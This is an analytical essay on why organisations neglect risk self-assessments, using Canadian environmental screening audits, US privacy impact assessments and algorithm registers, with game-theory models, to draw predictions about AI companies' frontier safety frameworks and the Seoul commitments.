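# Why voluntary risk self-assessments go unused, and what that predicts for AI safety commitments

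## What risk self-assessments are and how their use is measured

In a risk self-assessment, an organisation judges the dangers of its own activity, usually by filling in a form, checklist or register entry, and sometimes by writing a policy and then applying it. The practice took hold with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970. Governments have since copied it for privacy, data protection and algorithms, and in 2023 the companies that train the most capable AI models began writing their own versions. Organisations often don't do these assessments. In one case of very low use, four Canadian federal bodies applied a required environmental screening to 5 of the 1,705 proposals they sent to individual ministers between 2011 and 2014, according to figures in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Departmental Progress in Implementing Sustainable Development Strategies* (2015).

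Organisations are asked to assess their own risks because nobody else knows enough to do it. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Selbst gives such assessments two aims. They should make the builders of a system think about harm while the system is still easy to change, and they should leave a written record that outsiders can use later. Both aims depend on people inside the organisation, who hold the information and so have a lot of discretion over what they write down. That discretion makes it easier for a firm to avoid finding problems it would rather not find.

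### Four instruments

Most of the evidence on whether organisations do these assessments comes from four kinds of instrument. The simplest is the environmental screening form. Canada's version dates from 1990, and the government replaced it in April 2024. Under *The Cabinet Directive on the Environmental Assessment of Policy, Plan and Program*, officials drafting a proposal for a minister or for Cabinet were to do a "preliminary scan", a quick check for important environmental effects, good or bad. They were to do this as early as possible, before anyone made an irreversible decision. If the scan found such effects, the department did a full assessment, gave ministers the findings and published a statement. Otherwise, the process ended. The guidelines list "self-assessment" among their principles, meaning that each department decides how to do the work, does it and reports on it.

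A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a written analysis of how a system collects, uses and protects personal data. In the United States, a 2002 law requires federal agencies to do one before they develop or buy a computer system that handles identifiable information about members of the public, or before they start collecting such information electronically from ten or more people. The White House budget office, OMB (2003), requires the assessment to cover what the agency collects and why, whom it shares the data with, how people can refuse, and how it keeps the data secure. An official who is neither buying the system nor writing the assessment has to approve it, and the agency then publishes it unless there is a security reason not to. Agencies must also state which design choices they made because of the assessment, so an agency that changed nothing has to leave that part blank or give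 a false answer.

An algorithm register is a public list in which organisations describe the algorithmic systems they use. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government to publish such descriptions. The team responsible for a tool files a record once the tool reaches the pilot stage, if the tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public or deals with the public directly. A program that scores benefit claims needs a record, but one that sends out internal diary invitations does not. The record covers what the tool is for and what the team did to make sure it suits that purpose. The purpose of the register is to make these records public, in the hope that outsiders will read them and ask questions.

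The newest kind is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if a model reaches a set danger threshold. The evaluation group METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve published examples. The developer's staff run the tests, typically during training, before release and afterwards. If a model comes close to a threshold, the developer is supposed to tighten security around the model, restrict its use, or call a halt.

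### Degrees of obligation

These instruments differ a good deal in how binding they are, and the word "mandatory" in an official document is an unreliable sign of this. It helps to distinguish four degrees of obligation.

Some instruments are purely voluntary. The British government recommends that local councils file records in the algorithm register but does not require it. Other instruments are publicly promised, like the safety frameworks that AI companies committed in 2024 to write. Such a promise creates no legal duty, but journalists can criticize a company for breaking it.

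Other assessments are required on paper, but nobody enforces the requirement. The Canadian screening was one of these. The directive stated that "ministers expect" an assessment, and the guidelines under it described departments as "obligated" to do one. Departments applied the rule themselves, and an environment commissioner audited some of them years later. American PIAs are required by statute, but privacy experts told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that they saw no substantive way to enforce the requirement against a program that skips one. They also pointed to sensitive systems that had run for years with an inaccurate PIA or none at all (GAO, *Dedicated Leadership Can Improve Programs and Address Challenges*, 2022).

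A requirement counts as enforced when there is a gatekeeper, a person or body that can refuse to let the project proceed until the assessment exists. Canada moved in this direction when it replaced its old directive with the Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on Strategic Environmental and Economic Assessment*, which requires three central agencies to confirm that the assessment is complete before a proposal goes forward for decision. Finding out whether they actually send proposals back requires looking at practice. The British register has a weaker check. A department that wants approval for certain high-risk spending has to explain how it is meeting the register requirement. If it answers "no", it has to give its reasons, but the answer "will not lead to an automatic rejection", according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

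Most of the hard numbers concern unenforced duties, for the dull reason that auditors check duties and nobody audits an invitation. So how much can those numbers say about promises and purely voluntary schemes? Quite a lot, I would have to be shown otherwise to doubt it

A sceptic of voluntary schemes might argue that if departments ignore a duty to assess their own risks, they are unlikely to respond better to an invitation. Under a duty, they have all the reasons to act that they would have under an invitation, plus an instruction from above and some chance of an embarrassing audit.

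Low use of voluntary risk self-assessments is stronger evidence about how many eligible organisations will take part in a voluntary scheme than about whether a few closely watched firms will keep their public promises. Organisations that choose to sign up may be keener than the average department covered by a blanket rule, and a famous company's promise attracts attention that a scan in a ministry's files does not.

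### Four meanings of "used"

People who disagree about whether a risk self-assessment is "used" often mean different things by the word. An organisation can adopt the assessment by signing up or announcing a policy, and uptake is the share of eligible organisations that do so. It can complete the assessment in a given case, and the completion rate is the share of eligible projects, systems or proposals with a finished assessment. It can also do the assessment well. Finally, the assessment may be able to change a decision, which is its purpose.

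An organisation can manage the earlier steps and fail at the later ones. The Canada Revenue Agency screened its plan to move about 180,000 corporate taxpayers from paper to electronic filing and concluded that the environmental effect was negligible. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada calculated that the change would save about 28 million sheets of paper a year. The mistake did no harm because the effect was beneficial, but officials who missed it could presumably miss harmful effects too.

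Whether an assessment can change anything depends largely on when it starts. Of the 24 large US agencies that GAO surveyed, 20 rated PIAs as generally beneficial for affecting system design, but only six said they always start them early enough to do so, and the other 18 said "sometimes". The experts told GAO that when an agency starts late, the PIA tends to describe the system as it already stands. A completion rate counts such a PIA as a success, even though it is only paper compliance, which means completing an assessment without letting it affect decisions.

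### The denominator problem

Even the completion rate is hard to obtain. Suppose a government's algorithm register holds 100 records. The completion rate is 80% if its departments run 125 systems that belong there, but 5% if they run 2,000. The register looks the same either way, so someone has to count the missing systems, and usually only the organisations that failed to report them know about them.

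Some governments have tried to count the algorithmic tools they use. British departments had to map every tool in scope before publishing a record for each, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). In the Netherlands, auditors asked government organisations about their use of AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) found that 70 government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, of which 5% appeared in the national Algorithm Register.

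The 5% rate could be a good deal higher if it counted only the systems that had to be in the register. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that not all of the 433 systems had to be there, and that 167 were still experiments. But organisations also classify their own systems by risk, and the court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, observed that they have an incentive to choose "minimal risk" to escape further requirements. An organisation that does this reduces the number of systems counted in the denominator, which raises its completion rate even though nothing more has been completed.

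Organisations also don't always know how many of their systems or proposals require an assessment. Twelve of the 24 US agencies told GAO that their privacy office was only sometimes aware of every system that needed a PIA, and one said its office never was. In Canada, none of the four bodies in the 2015 audit kept a formal list of the proposals that required screening. They compiled lists when the auditors asked, and the auditors searched press releases to check for omissions.

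Exemptions also affect the measured rate. The later audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Departmental Progress in Implementing Sustainable Development Strategies* (2018), excluded 213 of 496 proposals as exempt before calculating a rate, and it did not examine proposals to individual ministers. The auditors had reviewed the exemptions and considered them proper. But the two audits' rates are comparable only if they count the same kinds of proposals, and readers can't tell that from the percentages alone.

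### The Seoul commitments

The most important public promise for AI is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed initially, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by February 2025, according to the news service MLex (2025). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks in time for the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

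*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each company to assessing a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitors how close the model is to crossing them. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds and what it will do if the model reaches them anyway. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

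For example, in the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, a model that reaches "High" capability, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" capability, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, needs them while it is still under development.

The remaining Seoul paragraphs cover staffing, further research and openness. Companies commit to publishing how they carry out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit justifies. They also commit to explaining "how, if at all" outsiders help judge the risks.

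The text uses the words "as appropriate" four times and contains no penalty for a company that misses the deadline, publishes something without substance, or crosses its own threshold and carries on. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change and give reasons.

### How a framework differs from a form

A frontier safety framework is like a screening form or a PIA in that the organisation that wants to go ahead also judges whether going ahead is safe, using information that outsiders mostly lack. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* does not count voluntary commitments as accountability, because its definition requires an actor who must explain itself and a separate forum that can question the actor, pass judgement and impose consequences. With a voluntary commitment, the actor and the forum are the same people. The report grants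 that such commitments still have important effects.

The main difference is that an AI developer writes the questions as well as the answers. A Canadian official could skip the scan or do it badly, but it had to be about the environment. Developers choose which dangers to assess, and their choices differ. Most of the frameworks that METR compared cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, while Cohere's concentrates on matters such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Companies that cover the same danger can also measure it differently. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks what the model would "uniquely enable". A model that gives real help, but no more than a rival's product already gives, could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

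This freedom can also produce a stronger instrument than an official would have written. A Canadian department whose scan found serious damage had to tell ministers but could proceed with their approval, whereas the Seoul signatories said they would stop.

Publishing a framework counts as adoption, but completion means using it to assess each model. Anyone can measure adoption by checking the list of signatories against the published frameworks. Completion is harder to measure because of the denominator problem: outsiders have no full list of the models that each company trains, particularly those it uses only internally. The commitments also apply only to "frontier" models, which match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a company somewhat behind its rivals can argue that it has nothing to assess.

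## Theory: when an organisation gains from assessing itself

An organisation that skips a risk assessment usually saves money by skipping it. A small model helps to show when that stops being true. Compared with doing nothing, completing an assessment is worth

B + qF − C − D

to the organisation that completes it. B is the value of what it learns. The chance that somebody notices a missing assessment is q, and F is what the organisation then loses, so qF is the expected loss it avoids. C is staff time and delay. D is the expected cost of having put a risk in writing, where a journalist or an opposing lawyer may find it later.

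Harm to outsiders counts in this sum only if it also affects the organisation. So an assessment that would save the public a lot of money can still leave the department that has to write it worse off.

### A worked example

To illustrate the model, I use invented numbers, in thousands of dollars. A full assessment has B = 2, C = 5 and D = 3. A token assessment, in which someone just writes "no significant effects", has C = 1. Its B and D are zero because the organisation learns nothing from it and records nothing awkward. If somebody notices that there is no assessment at all, the organisation loses 50.

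| Situation | Full assessment | Token assessment | No assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks (q = 0) | −6 | −1 | 0 |
| Checks are rare (q = 1%) | −5.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A gatekeeper accepts anything (q = 1) | 44 | 49 | 0 |
| A gatekeeper rejects token work | 44 | −1 | 0 |

When checks are absent or rare, the organisation does best by doing nothing. A token assessment becomes better than doing nothing once the chance of detection passes 2%, and a full one once it passes 12%. The token assessment always leaves the organisation 5 units better off than the full one, because both protect it equally well against the charge of having done nothing. More frequent audits don't change this if the auditors only check that a document exists.

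A gatekeeper notices every missing assessment, which raises q to 1. On these numbers, every organisation then completes the token version. Selbst likewise argues that fining companies for skipping an algorithmic impact assessment doesn't guarantee quality and encourages them to treat the assessment as one more form to fill in.

The full assessment is the organisation's best option only when the gatekeeper rejects enough token assessments. If a rejected organisation loses the whole 50, the gatekeeper has to catch slightly more than one token assessment in ten. If the organisation can resubmit and loses only 10, the gatekeeper has to catch more than half.

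An organisation would also do the full assessment without being checked if what it learned was worth more than 8 to it. That is probably true of a chemical company that might blow up its own plant, but probably not of a department that might slightly worsen air quality in another part of the country.

The model unrealistically treats an organisation as one person weighing costs against benefits. The project team bears C, while a different office may get B. A team that has never heard of the form also hasn't weighed B against C. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, includes lack of information and capacity among the reasons why firms, especially small ones, fail to do what they signed up for. Where that is the cause, training and templates should help more than a bigger penalty.

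### The threat of a law

Nobody fines a company for breaking a voluntary promise, so F has to come from somewhere else, and it could come from the threat of legislation. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a polluter that can either agree to clean up or risk a law that would force it to. In the model, with a single firm, there is always some agreement that suits both the firm and the regulator, and the firm generally promises more as the law becomes more likely. If the law is likely enough, the firm may clean up by the amount that is best for society.

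This sounds like common sense, but it can fail. In the model that Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, built, a campaign group decides whether to pay for a push for legislation, and the industry can keep the group at home by cleaning up somewhat beforehand. Suppose the law would demand half a unit of clean-up and campaigning costs the group the equivalent of 0.05 units. Their formulas then give the following results:

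- If a bill would have a 15% chance of passing, the industry does best to clean up 0.17 units, which is enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble.
- At 30%, it does best to do nothing. Keeping the campaigners at home would now take 0.33 units, and the industry would rather gamble on the bill failing.
- At 90%, it returns to voluntary action and cleans up 0.44 units, slightly less than the law would have required.

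So a threat that grows from slight to moderate can reduce voluntary effort. Firms can also lobby to weaken the threatened law, a possibility that Glachant (2004) builds into the theory in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*. And a voluntary programme may persuade legislators that they no longer need to act. Potoski and Prakash call this view the preemption perspective. They think it plausible for some programmes, though it doesn't explain why campaign groups hostile to business set up programmes of their own.

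A threat against a whole industry is also a problem because each firm would like the others to do the work of averting it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The government wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms if they miss the target. If both cut by 2 units, each earns $96. If one firm makes the whole cut, it earns $84 and the other still earns $100. If neither cuts, the tax leaves each with $64.

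Each firm would prefer to be the one that does nothing, but if it knows its rival will do nothing, it still earns more by making the whole cut ($84) than by paying the tax ($64). So one firm complies, the other free-rides, and the industry meets its target. Dawson and Segerson get the same kind of result with many firms, where some participate and the rest don't. The arrangement becomes less stable as the target gets stricter. If the government wants only 12 units in total, a firm that makes the whole cut alone earns $36, the same as it would have after the tax, so both firms may well do nothing.

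Partial uptake can therefore be good enough for reducing pollution, because one firm can cut its emissions by more to make up for another. It is much less reassuring for risk assessments, because a firm can't assess the risks of a rival's AI model whose internals it has never seen.

### Clubs and shared reputations

A firm may also gain from being seen to be careful. Potoski and Prakash treat voluntary programmes as clubs. Members must meet the club's standards, and in return they get a good name that non-members can't use. One member's use of the name doesn't leave less for the others.

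This adds a reputation term, R, to the model. Suppose nobody checks, and outsiders give credit worth 2 to any firm that publishes an assessment. The token assessment is now worth 1 and the full one −4, so firms publish token assessments. Suppose instead that outsiders can tell the two apart and give credit worth 7 only to the full one. The full assessment is then worth 1 and the token one −1, so firms publish full assessments. A club therefore has to make the difference visible, and Potoski and Prakash list three ways to do so: outside audits, disclosure, and sanctions for members that break the rules.

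All of this puts off potential members. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe a tension in every such club between attracting members and upholding standards. Strict standards may keep a club small, but lax ones make its badge worthless. Even a strict club loses some of its value if everyone joins, because membership no longer distinguishes anyone. So many of the best-known AI developers signed the Seoul commitments that customers can learn very little from a signature about which of them is careful.

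The club theory also depends on people caring about the programme. Potoski and Prakash describe an experiment in which women were more likely to buy clothes when they learned that the clothes were made under a programme to reduce water pollution, but men and shoppers in outlet stores didn't respond. For the theory to work on frontier developers, their customers, investors or employees would have to care about safety frameworks and be able to tell a good one from a bad one.

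Sometimes a whole industry shares one reputation, and nobody can exclude the careless firms from it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King compare such a reputation to a shared fishery or forest. If outsiders can't tell firms apart, one firm's accident harms them all. They cite a finding that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rival firms fell by 1% on average. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the founding chairman of the American nuclear industry's safety institute said that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee".

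Firms that share a risk each have a reason to want the others to be careful. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) says that concern for a shared reputation lay behind the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. But a firm that does nothing also benefits from the improved reputation. Plenty of self-regulation exists, even though older theories of collective action implied that this free-riding would prevent it from ever starting.

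Industries can overcome free riding in a few ways. A very large firm may have so much to lose that it makes the effort whatever the others do. Members may also be able to punish or expel free riders. Yue and Ingram's *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* argues that this can work, based on the history of the New York Clearing House Association, a group of banks. Fauchart and Cowan's *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* suggests that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its weakest member. If so, a firm that is already careful gains little from taking more care, and would do better to direct its effort at the weakest member.

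Frontier AI has few firms, most of them large, which should make this easier. But Barnett and King point out that antitrust law often prevents an industry body from punishing its members. It is also unclear how the leading American companies could keep a careless Chinese company from damaging AI's reputation, or how Chinese companies could do the same with a careless American one.

### Assessments for show

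In the example above, an organisation gained from a token assessment as soon as outsiders gave credit for publishing anything at all. In 1977 the sociologists Meyer and Rowan gave a general account of why organisations do so much work of this kind. An organisation adopts the departments, rules and procedures that people expect of a responsible body, because looking irresponsible would harm it. A company puts up no-smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. It commissions economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes, and if a plan fails, its managers can point to the forecasts to show that they were prudent.

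An organisation's formal procedures often don't fit its real work, and close inspection would reveal this. So the organisation keeps the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It avoids collecting figures that would show the gap, as when a hospital tries to ignore its cure rates. The organisation's overseers often go along with this because they also prefer to assume that everyone is acting in good faith. On this account, an organisation can comply only on paper for decades without anybody setting out to deceive.

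Decoupling works only with an audience, however. The Canadian departments in the 2015 audit mostly didn't do even a token scan. Hardly anyone outside a department would have seen a scan that found nothing, so there was little reason to produce one for show. The theory fits published documents, such as frontier safety frameworks, better than it fits papers in a ministry's files. It is also a bit too easy to apply, because a critic can call any completed assessment ceremonial. We can test it by checking whether assessments ever change decisions. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse, and thought that displays of good faith might commit staff to making things work.

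In 1992, the sociologist Lauren Edelman extended this account to the law. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, she started from the US Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it and so left employers to decide what the word meant and to measure their own compliance. In Selbst's account of the later argument, employers responded with personnel offices, diversity officers and training, and judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance, even where the workplace was no more equal than before.

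In the model, the gatekeeper learns from the firms what an acceptable assessment looks like, and so ends up accepting token ones. This is harder to fix than a shortage of inspectors, because extra inspectors would apply the same low standard. Developers of frontier AI have ample opportunity to influence the standard in this way, because they choose their own danger thresholds.

Symbolic compliance isn't inevitable, though. Edelman allowed that committed staff can turn an empty procedure into a real one. Selbst also cites research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who argued that companies took privacy more seriously once they treated it as an ordinary business risk, so translating a public goal into corporate language doesn't always ruin it. Selbst proposes that the law set clear minimum standards, because firms can only reinterpret what is vague, but firms may then treat the minimum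 as the goal.

### Knowledge that creates liability

An assessment that finds a danger also produces evidence that the organisation knew about it. If the product later hurts someone, that evidence may help the victim's lawyers. A manager who expects this may skip the assessment or write a vague one. Selbst names liability avoidance and the profit motive as reasons companies will find it hard to consider social harms early and honestly.

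This complicates the case for publishing assessments. Publication raises q by making omissions easier to notice, and R by letting outsiders reward good work. But it also raises D, and Selbst expects companies that must publish to write more vaguely. Under European data protection law, companies do assessments with regulatory oversight but don't necessarily publish them.

The weak point is that D could just as well be negative. A court may consider a company negligent because it never assessed its risks, and Meyer and Rowan's unread forecasts were useful as a defence after something went wrong. If the written record benefited the organisation by 3 instead of harming it by 3, the full assessment in the example would break even without any enforcement and would do better than the token one.

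Presumably the sign of D depends on what the organisation does next. A written record of a danger helps the organisation in court if it then fixed the problem, but is very damaging if it ignored it. That would make written assessments least attractive to the organisations that intend to go ahead regardless. This theory is difficult to test because firms that decide not to assess themselves rarely record their reasons.

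### When the cost depends on rivals

For a government department, C is mostly staff time. For an AI developer in a race, C can include losing the market, and the size of that loss depends on what its rivals do. In the table below, which is another invented illustration, two firms have each promised to hold back a new model until its safeguards are ready and must now decide whether to keep that promise. Firm 1's payoff is listed first.

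| | Firm 2 keeps its promise | Firm 2 breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 keeps its promise | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| Firm 1 breaks its promise | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

If both firms keep the promise, they share the market and the public's trust. If only one breaks it, that firm takes most of the customers but also all the blame, so its payoff is 8 and the other firm's is 2. If both break it, they still share the market, but the public trusts them less.

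A firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival keeps the promise, the firm gets 10 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. If the rival breaks the promise, the firm gets 2 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. It is stable for both firms to keep the promise, and also for both to break it. On these numbers, a firm should keep its promise only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 60%. Two firms that would both prefer to be careful can therefore end up careless because neither trusts the other enough. Some frontier safety frameworks contain a clause that ties the company's safeguards to its rivals' conduct, which makes sense in this situation.

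The incentives in the table above are the reverse of those in Dawson and Segerson's pollution example, where a firm does less if it expects the other to do more. Inspection by a trusted outsider could be enough of a remedy for the firms in the table, because they need proof that their rivals are keeping the promise. In the pollution example, such proof would encourage a firm to do less.

This result depends on a firm getting only 8 if it alone breaks the promise. If it got 12, each firm would break the promise whatever the other did, and proof of the rival's good conduct wouldn't help. Only a penalty larger than 2 for breaking it could then keep the careful outcome stable. Nobody outside the companies knows which case better describes frontier AI, and the companies may not know either.

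According to a study of American trucking that Selbst describes, social pressure without regulation probably does little for the environment in very competitive industries, but trucking companies with large fleets and well-known names are more likely to do more than the law requires. Frontier developers compete fiercely and are also well known, so the study gives some reason to expect them to do more than the law requires and some reason to doubt it.

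### Six predictions

Several of these theories lead to the same expectations, and some of them can be tested against what organisations have actually done.

1. Where nobody checks, most organisations will leave a risk assessment undone, even if a rule requires it. Completion rates will be far higher where a gatekeeper can hold up the project. High completion among ordinary organisations that face no checks would count against this.
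2. A gatekeeper who only checks that an assessment exists will mostly receive token ones. Quality will improve where somebody reads the assessments and sends poor ones back.
3. Organisations will do what outsiders can see, such as publishing a policy, more reliably than what outsiders can't see, such as applying the policy to every project. They will be vaguest about dangers that a court or a newspaper could hold against them.
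4. Voluntary effort will increase when a law looks close and fade when the prospect of a law recedes. Because of Lyon and Maxwell's result, small changes in a weak threat are a poor test of this, and the best test is a serious threat that appears or disappears.
5. An industry will assess itself seriously if one firm's failure would badly hurt the others and the members can punish or expel a careless firm. Programmes without sanctions will attract free riders, and their members will perform no better than non-members.
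6. Firms will keep costly promises while their main rivals do, and will weaken or postpone them when a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards. A developer that held back a valuable model for safety reasons while its competitors released theirs would be evidence against this.

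## Government audits of environmental screening in Canada

Canada's environmental screening is a good test of the prediction that organisations skip assessments when nobody checks. Departments had to do the same screening for proposals to their own minister as for proposals to Cabinet, and they faced no penalty for skipping it in either case. For several years, auditors counted how often departments did the screening.

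### How the screening worked

Before considering a draft's environmental effects, an official had to decide whether it was a policy, plan or program proposal and whether it was a special case, meaning an emergency, a matter too urgent for the normal Cabinet process, or something the government had already assessed. An official who decided that the draft was not a proposal, or that it was a special case, could stop there but had to record that conclusion.

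The guidelines attached to the Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Environmental Assessment of Policy, Plan and Program Proposals* list six things to consider in the scan, including whether the proposal affects natural resources and whether it involves a new technology with environmental implications. According to the guidelines, the process doesn't necessarily take specialist knowledge or much time. The effort of completing the form therefore seems unlikely to explain the results.

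The auditors worked for the Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, in the Auditor General's office. They asked each department for a list of its proposals and a list of its finished scans, then matched the two. They counted a proposal without a matching scan as unscreened, even if the department had done the scan and lost the paperwork. Canadian Heritage, which couldn't show any scans, replied that its records had "inadequately captured" its work.

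The lists of proposals were also unreliable. In 2016, departments told the Office of the Auditor General of Canada that their tracking systems didn't mark which documents the directive covered, so staff had to search for them by hand.

### One form, two routes

The table shows how many proposals departments screened in each audit. The Cabinet column includes submissions to the Treasury Board, the Cabinet committee that approves spending. The 2015 totals are sums of the departmental figures from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada.

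| Audit | Bodies | Proposals from | To an individual minister | To Cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 | 2011–2014 | 5 of 1,705 (0.3%) | 110 of 250 (44%) |
| 2016 | 5 | 2013–2015 | 42 of 263 (16%) | 56 of 243 (23%) |
| 2017 | 6 | 2013–2016 | 9 of 183 (5%) | 71 of 176 (40%) |
| 2018 | 26 | 2017 | not examined | 263 of 283 (93%) |

The first three audits covered 15 departments and agencies, which together screened 35% of the proposals they sent to Cabinet and less than 3% of those they sent to individual ministers.

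The gap also appears within single departments. Fisheries and Oceans screened 55 of its 72 Cabinet proposals but none of the 488 it sent to its minister. Justice screened 34 of its 55 Cabinet proposals but none of the 52 it sent to its minister. These departments clearly knew about the form and how to fill it in. Some had written internal guidance for Cabinet proposals but none for proposals to the minister.

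Minor proposals may account for part of the gap. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada sent its minister 1,024 proposals in four years, about one every working day, so many of them must have been minor. Several departments promised the auditors that they would define "proposal". But departments also failed to apply the directive to some large proposals. For example, Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada agreed to hand over up to 60 acres of protected heritage land for a new hospital without applying it.

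Cabinet proposals also have more readers, including officials outside the department who might ask awkward questions. That may be enough to explain much of the difference, because the Cabinet route didn't have a working compliance check either. Under the guidelines, the central agencies, which manage Cabinet business and spending, were supposed to work with departments to make sure they had considered the directive. In 2017 the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the Privy Council Office, the agency that supports Cabinet, had no evidence of doing this between January 2013 and August 2016.

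Having Cabinet as the reader wasn't enough to get all the bodies to screen their proposals. Canadian Heritage, National Defence, Public Safety and Veterans Affairs together screened 8 of their 335 Cabinet proposals, or 2%, while the other eleven bodies screened 69% of theirs. The overall average of 35% therefore describes few of the bodies, since most screened fairly often and a few almost never did.

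### Two agencies that did the work anyway

Nearly all of the screened proposals to individual ministers came from two agencies. Parks Canada screened 41 of its 44, and the Public Health Agency screened 9 of its 11, as well as all 33 of its proposals to Cabinet. The other 13 bodies screened 6 of their 2,096 proposals to individual ministers.

Parks Canada's record is easy to explain because looking after the environment is a large part of its job. It even assessed some proposals that never went to a minister. The Public Health Agency's record is harder for the theory to explain, because it had no obvious reason to care more than other agencies. It had updated its guidance and retrained its senior analysts, but that doesn't explain why it made the effort.

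In a committee hearing transcribed in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #88 for Environment and Sustainable Development*, an MP asked the commissioner, Julie Gelfand, what the two agencies were doing differently. She replied, "I would suspect part of it was leadership," and also mentioned political will within the department. She made clear that this was a guess, and "leadership" can explain almost any result after the fact. Still, some organisations will assess themselves properly when nobody makes them, as two of the fifteen in this sample did.

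### Screenings that nobody could find

Public Safety Canada had one of the worst records. After a train carrying crude oil derailed and exploded in the town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013, spilling 6 million litres, the department proposed cleaning up the soil and water. The government approved $95 million for the clean-up seven months later. The department had not done the environmental screening, although its proposal mentioned some environmental considerations. Treasury Board officials had no evidence that they had asked about the screening.

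The auditors also found ten Cabinet proposals, seven from Public Safety and three from the Canada Border Services Agency, which stated that the department had applied the directive, but they found no evidence that it had. If they had accepted these statements, the Cabinet completion rate in the 2017 audit would have been 46% instead of 40%.

Public Safety's published reports had the same problem on a larger scale. For two consecutive financial years, the department reported that its screening process showed its proposals had benefited the government's environmental goals, although it had not screened any proposals in either year.

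The auditors didn't establish whether anyone meant to deceive. An official may have copied a standard sentence from an older proposal. Writing that an assessment exists takes much less work than doing one, and a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell whether the assessment was done, so self-reported completion rates deserve some suspicion.

### The rise to 93%

After three years of poor results, the commissioner re-examined all 26 bodies that contribute to the federal sustainable development strategy. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that they had applied the directive to 263 of 283 Cabinet proposals in 2017. Seventeen bodies had applied it to every proposal. National Defence had improved from 4 of 122 proposals to 26 of 26, and Canadian Heritage from 0 of 85 to 16 of 18. The Treasury Board's secretariat, one of the agencies responsible for checking on the others,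 had applied it to 8 of 11.

The 26 bodies included some that the earlier counts had not covered, but this did not distort the comparison. The 15 bodies from the earlier audits screened 123 of 130 Cabinet proposals in 2017, or 95%, up from 35%.

Exemptions don't explain the rise in compliance either. They removed 43% of the year's proposals from the count, some on grounds that weren't in the directive. The Department of Justice, for example, treated extra money for immigration and refugee legal aid as a routine financial matter. But even if every exempt proposal counted as a failure, the compliance rate would be 53%, still higher than in any of the earlier audits.

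### Why did it rise?

Auditors had been naming departments every year, and at around the same time the Privy Council Office introduced a new Cabinet template and departments rewrote their internal guidance.

The argument for the audits is that they embarrassed people. The National Observer (2017) reported the missing Lac-Mégantic assessment on the day the audit was published and named the department responsible. The departments with the worst published figures also improved the most, though they had the most room to improve.

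Shaming particular departments doesn't seem to have been essential to getting them to screen their proposals. In 2017, the 15 bodies with published completion rates screened 95% of their proposals, and the 11 without screened 92% (140 of 153). Global Affairs, which had not appeared in any of the earlier audits, screened all 17 of its proposals. Perhaps the 11 had watched what happened to the others and expected to be next, since the commissioner's plan covered all 26 bodies. If so, the audits could have worked as a general threat.

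The template fits this pattern better because it reached every department at once. From August 2016, any department taking a proposal to Cabinet had to fill in a section on environmental considerations. The departments in the 2017 audit filled it in every time it applied. But the template asked only whether the department had done a detailed assessment, not whether it had done the preliminary scan. The Privy Council Office agreed to add a question about the scan by September 2017, when most of the year covered by the 2018 audit had already passed. If the template caused the rise, it did so mainly by reminding people that they had to write about the environment.

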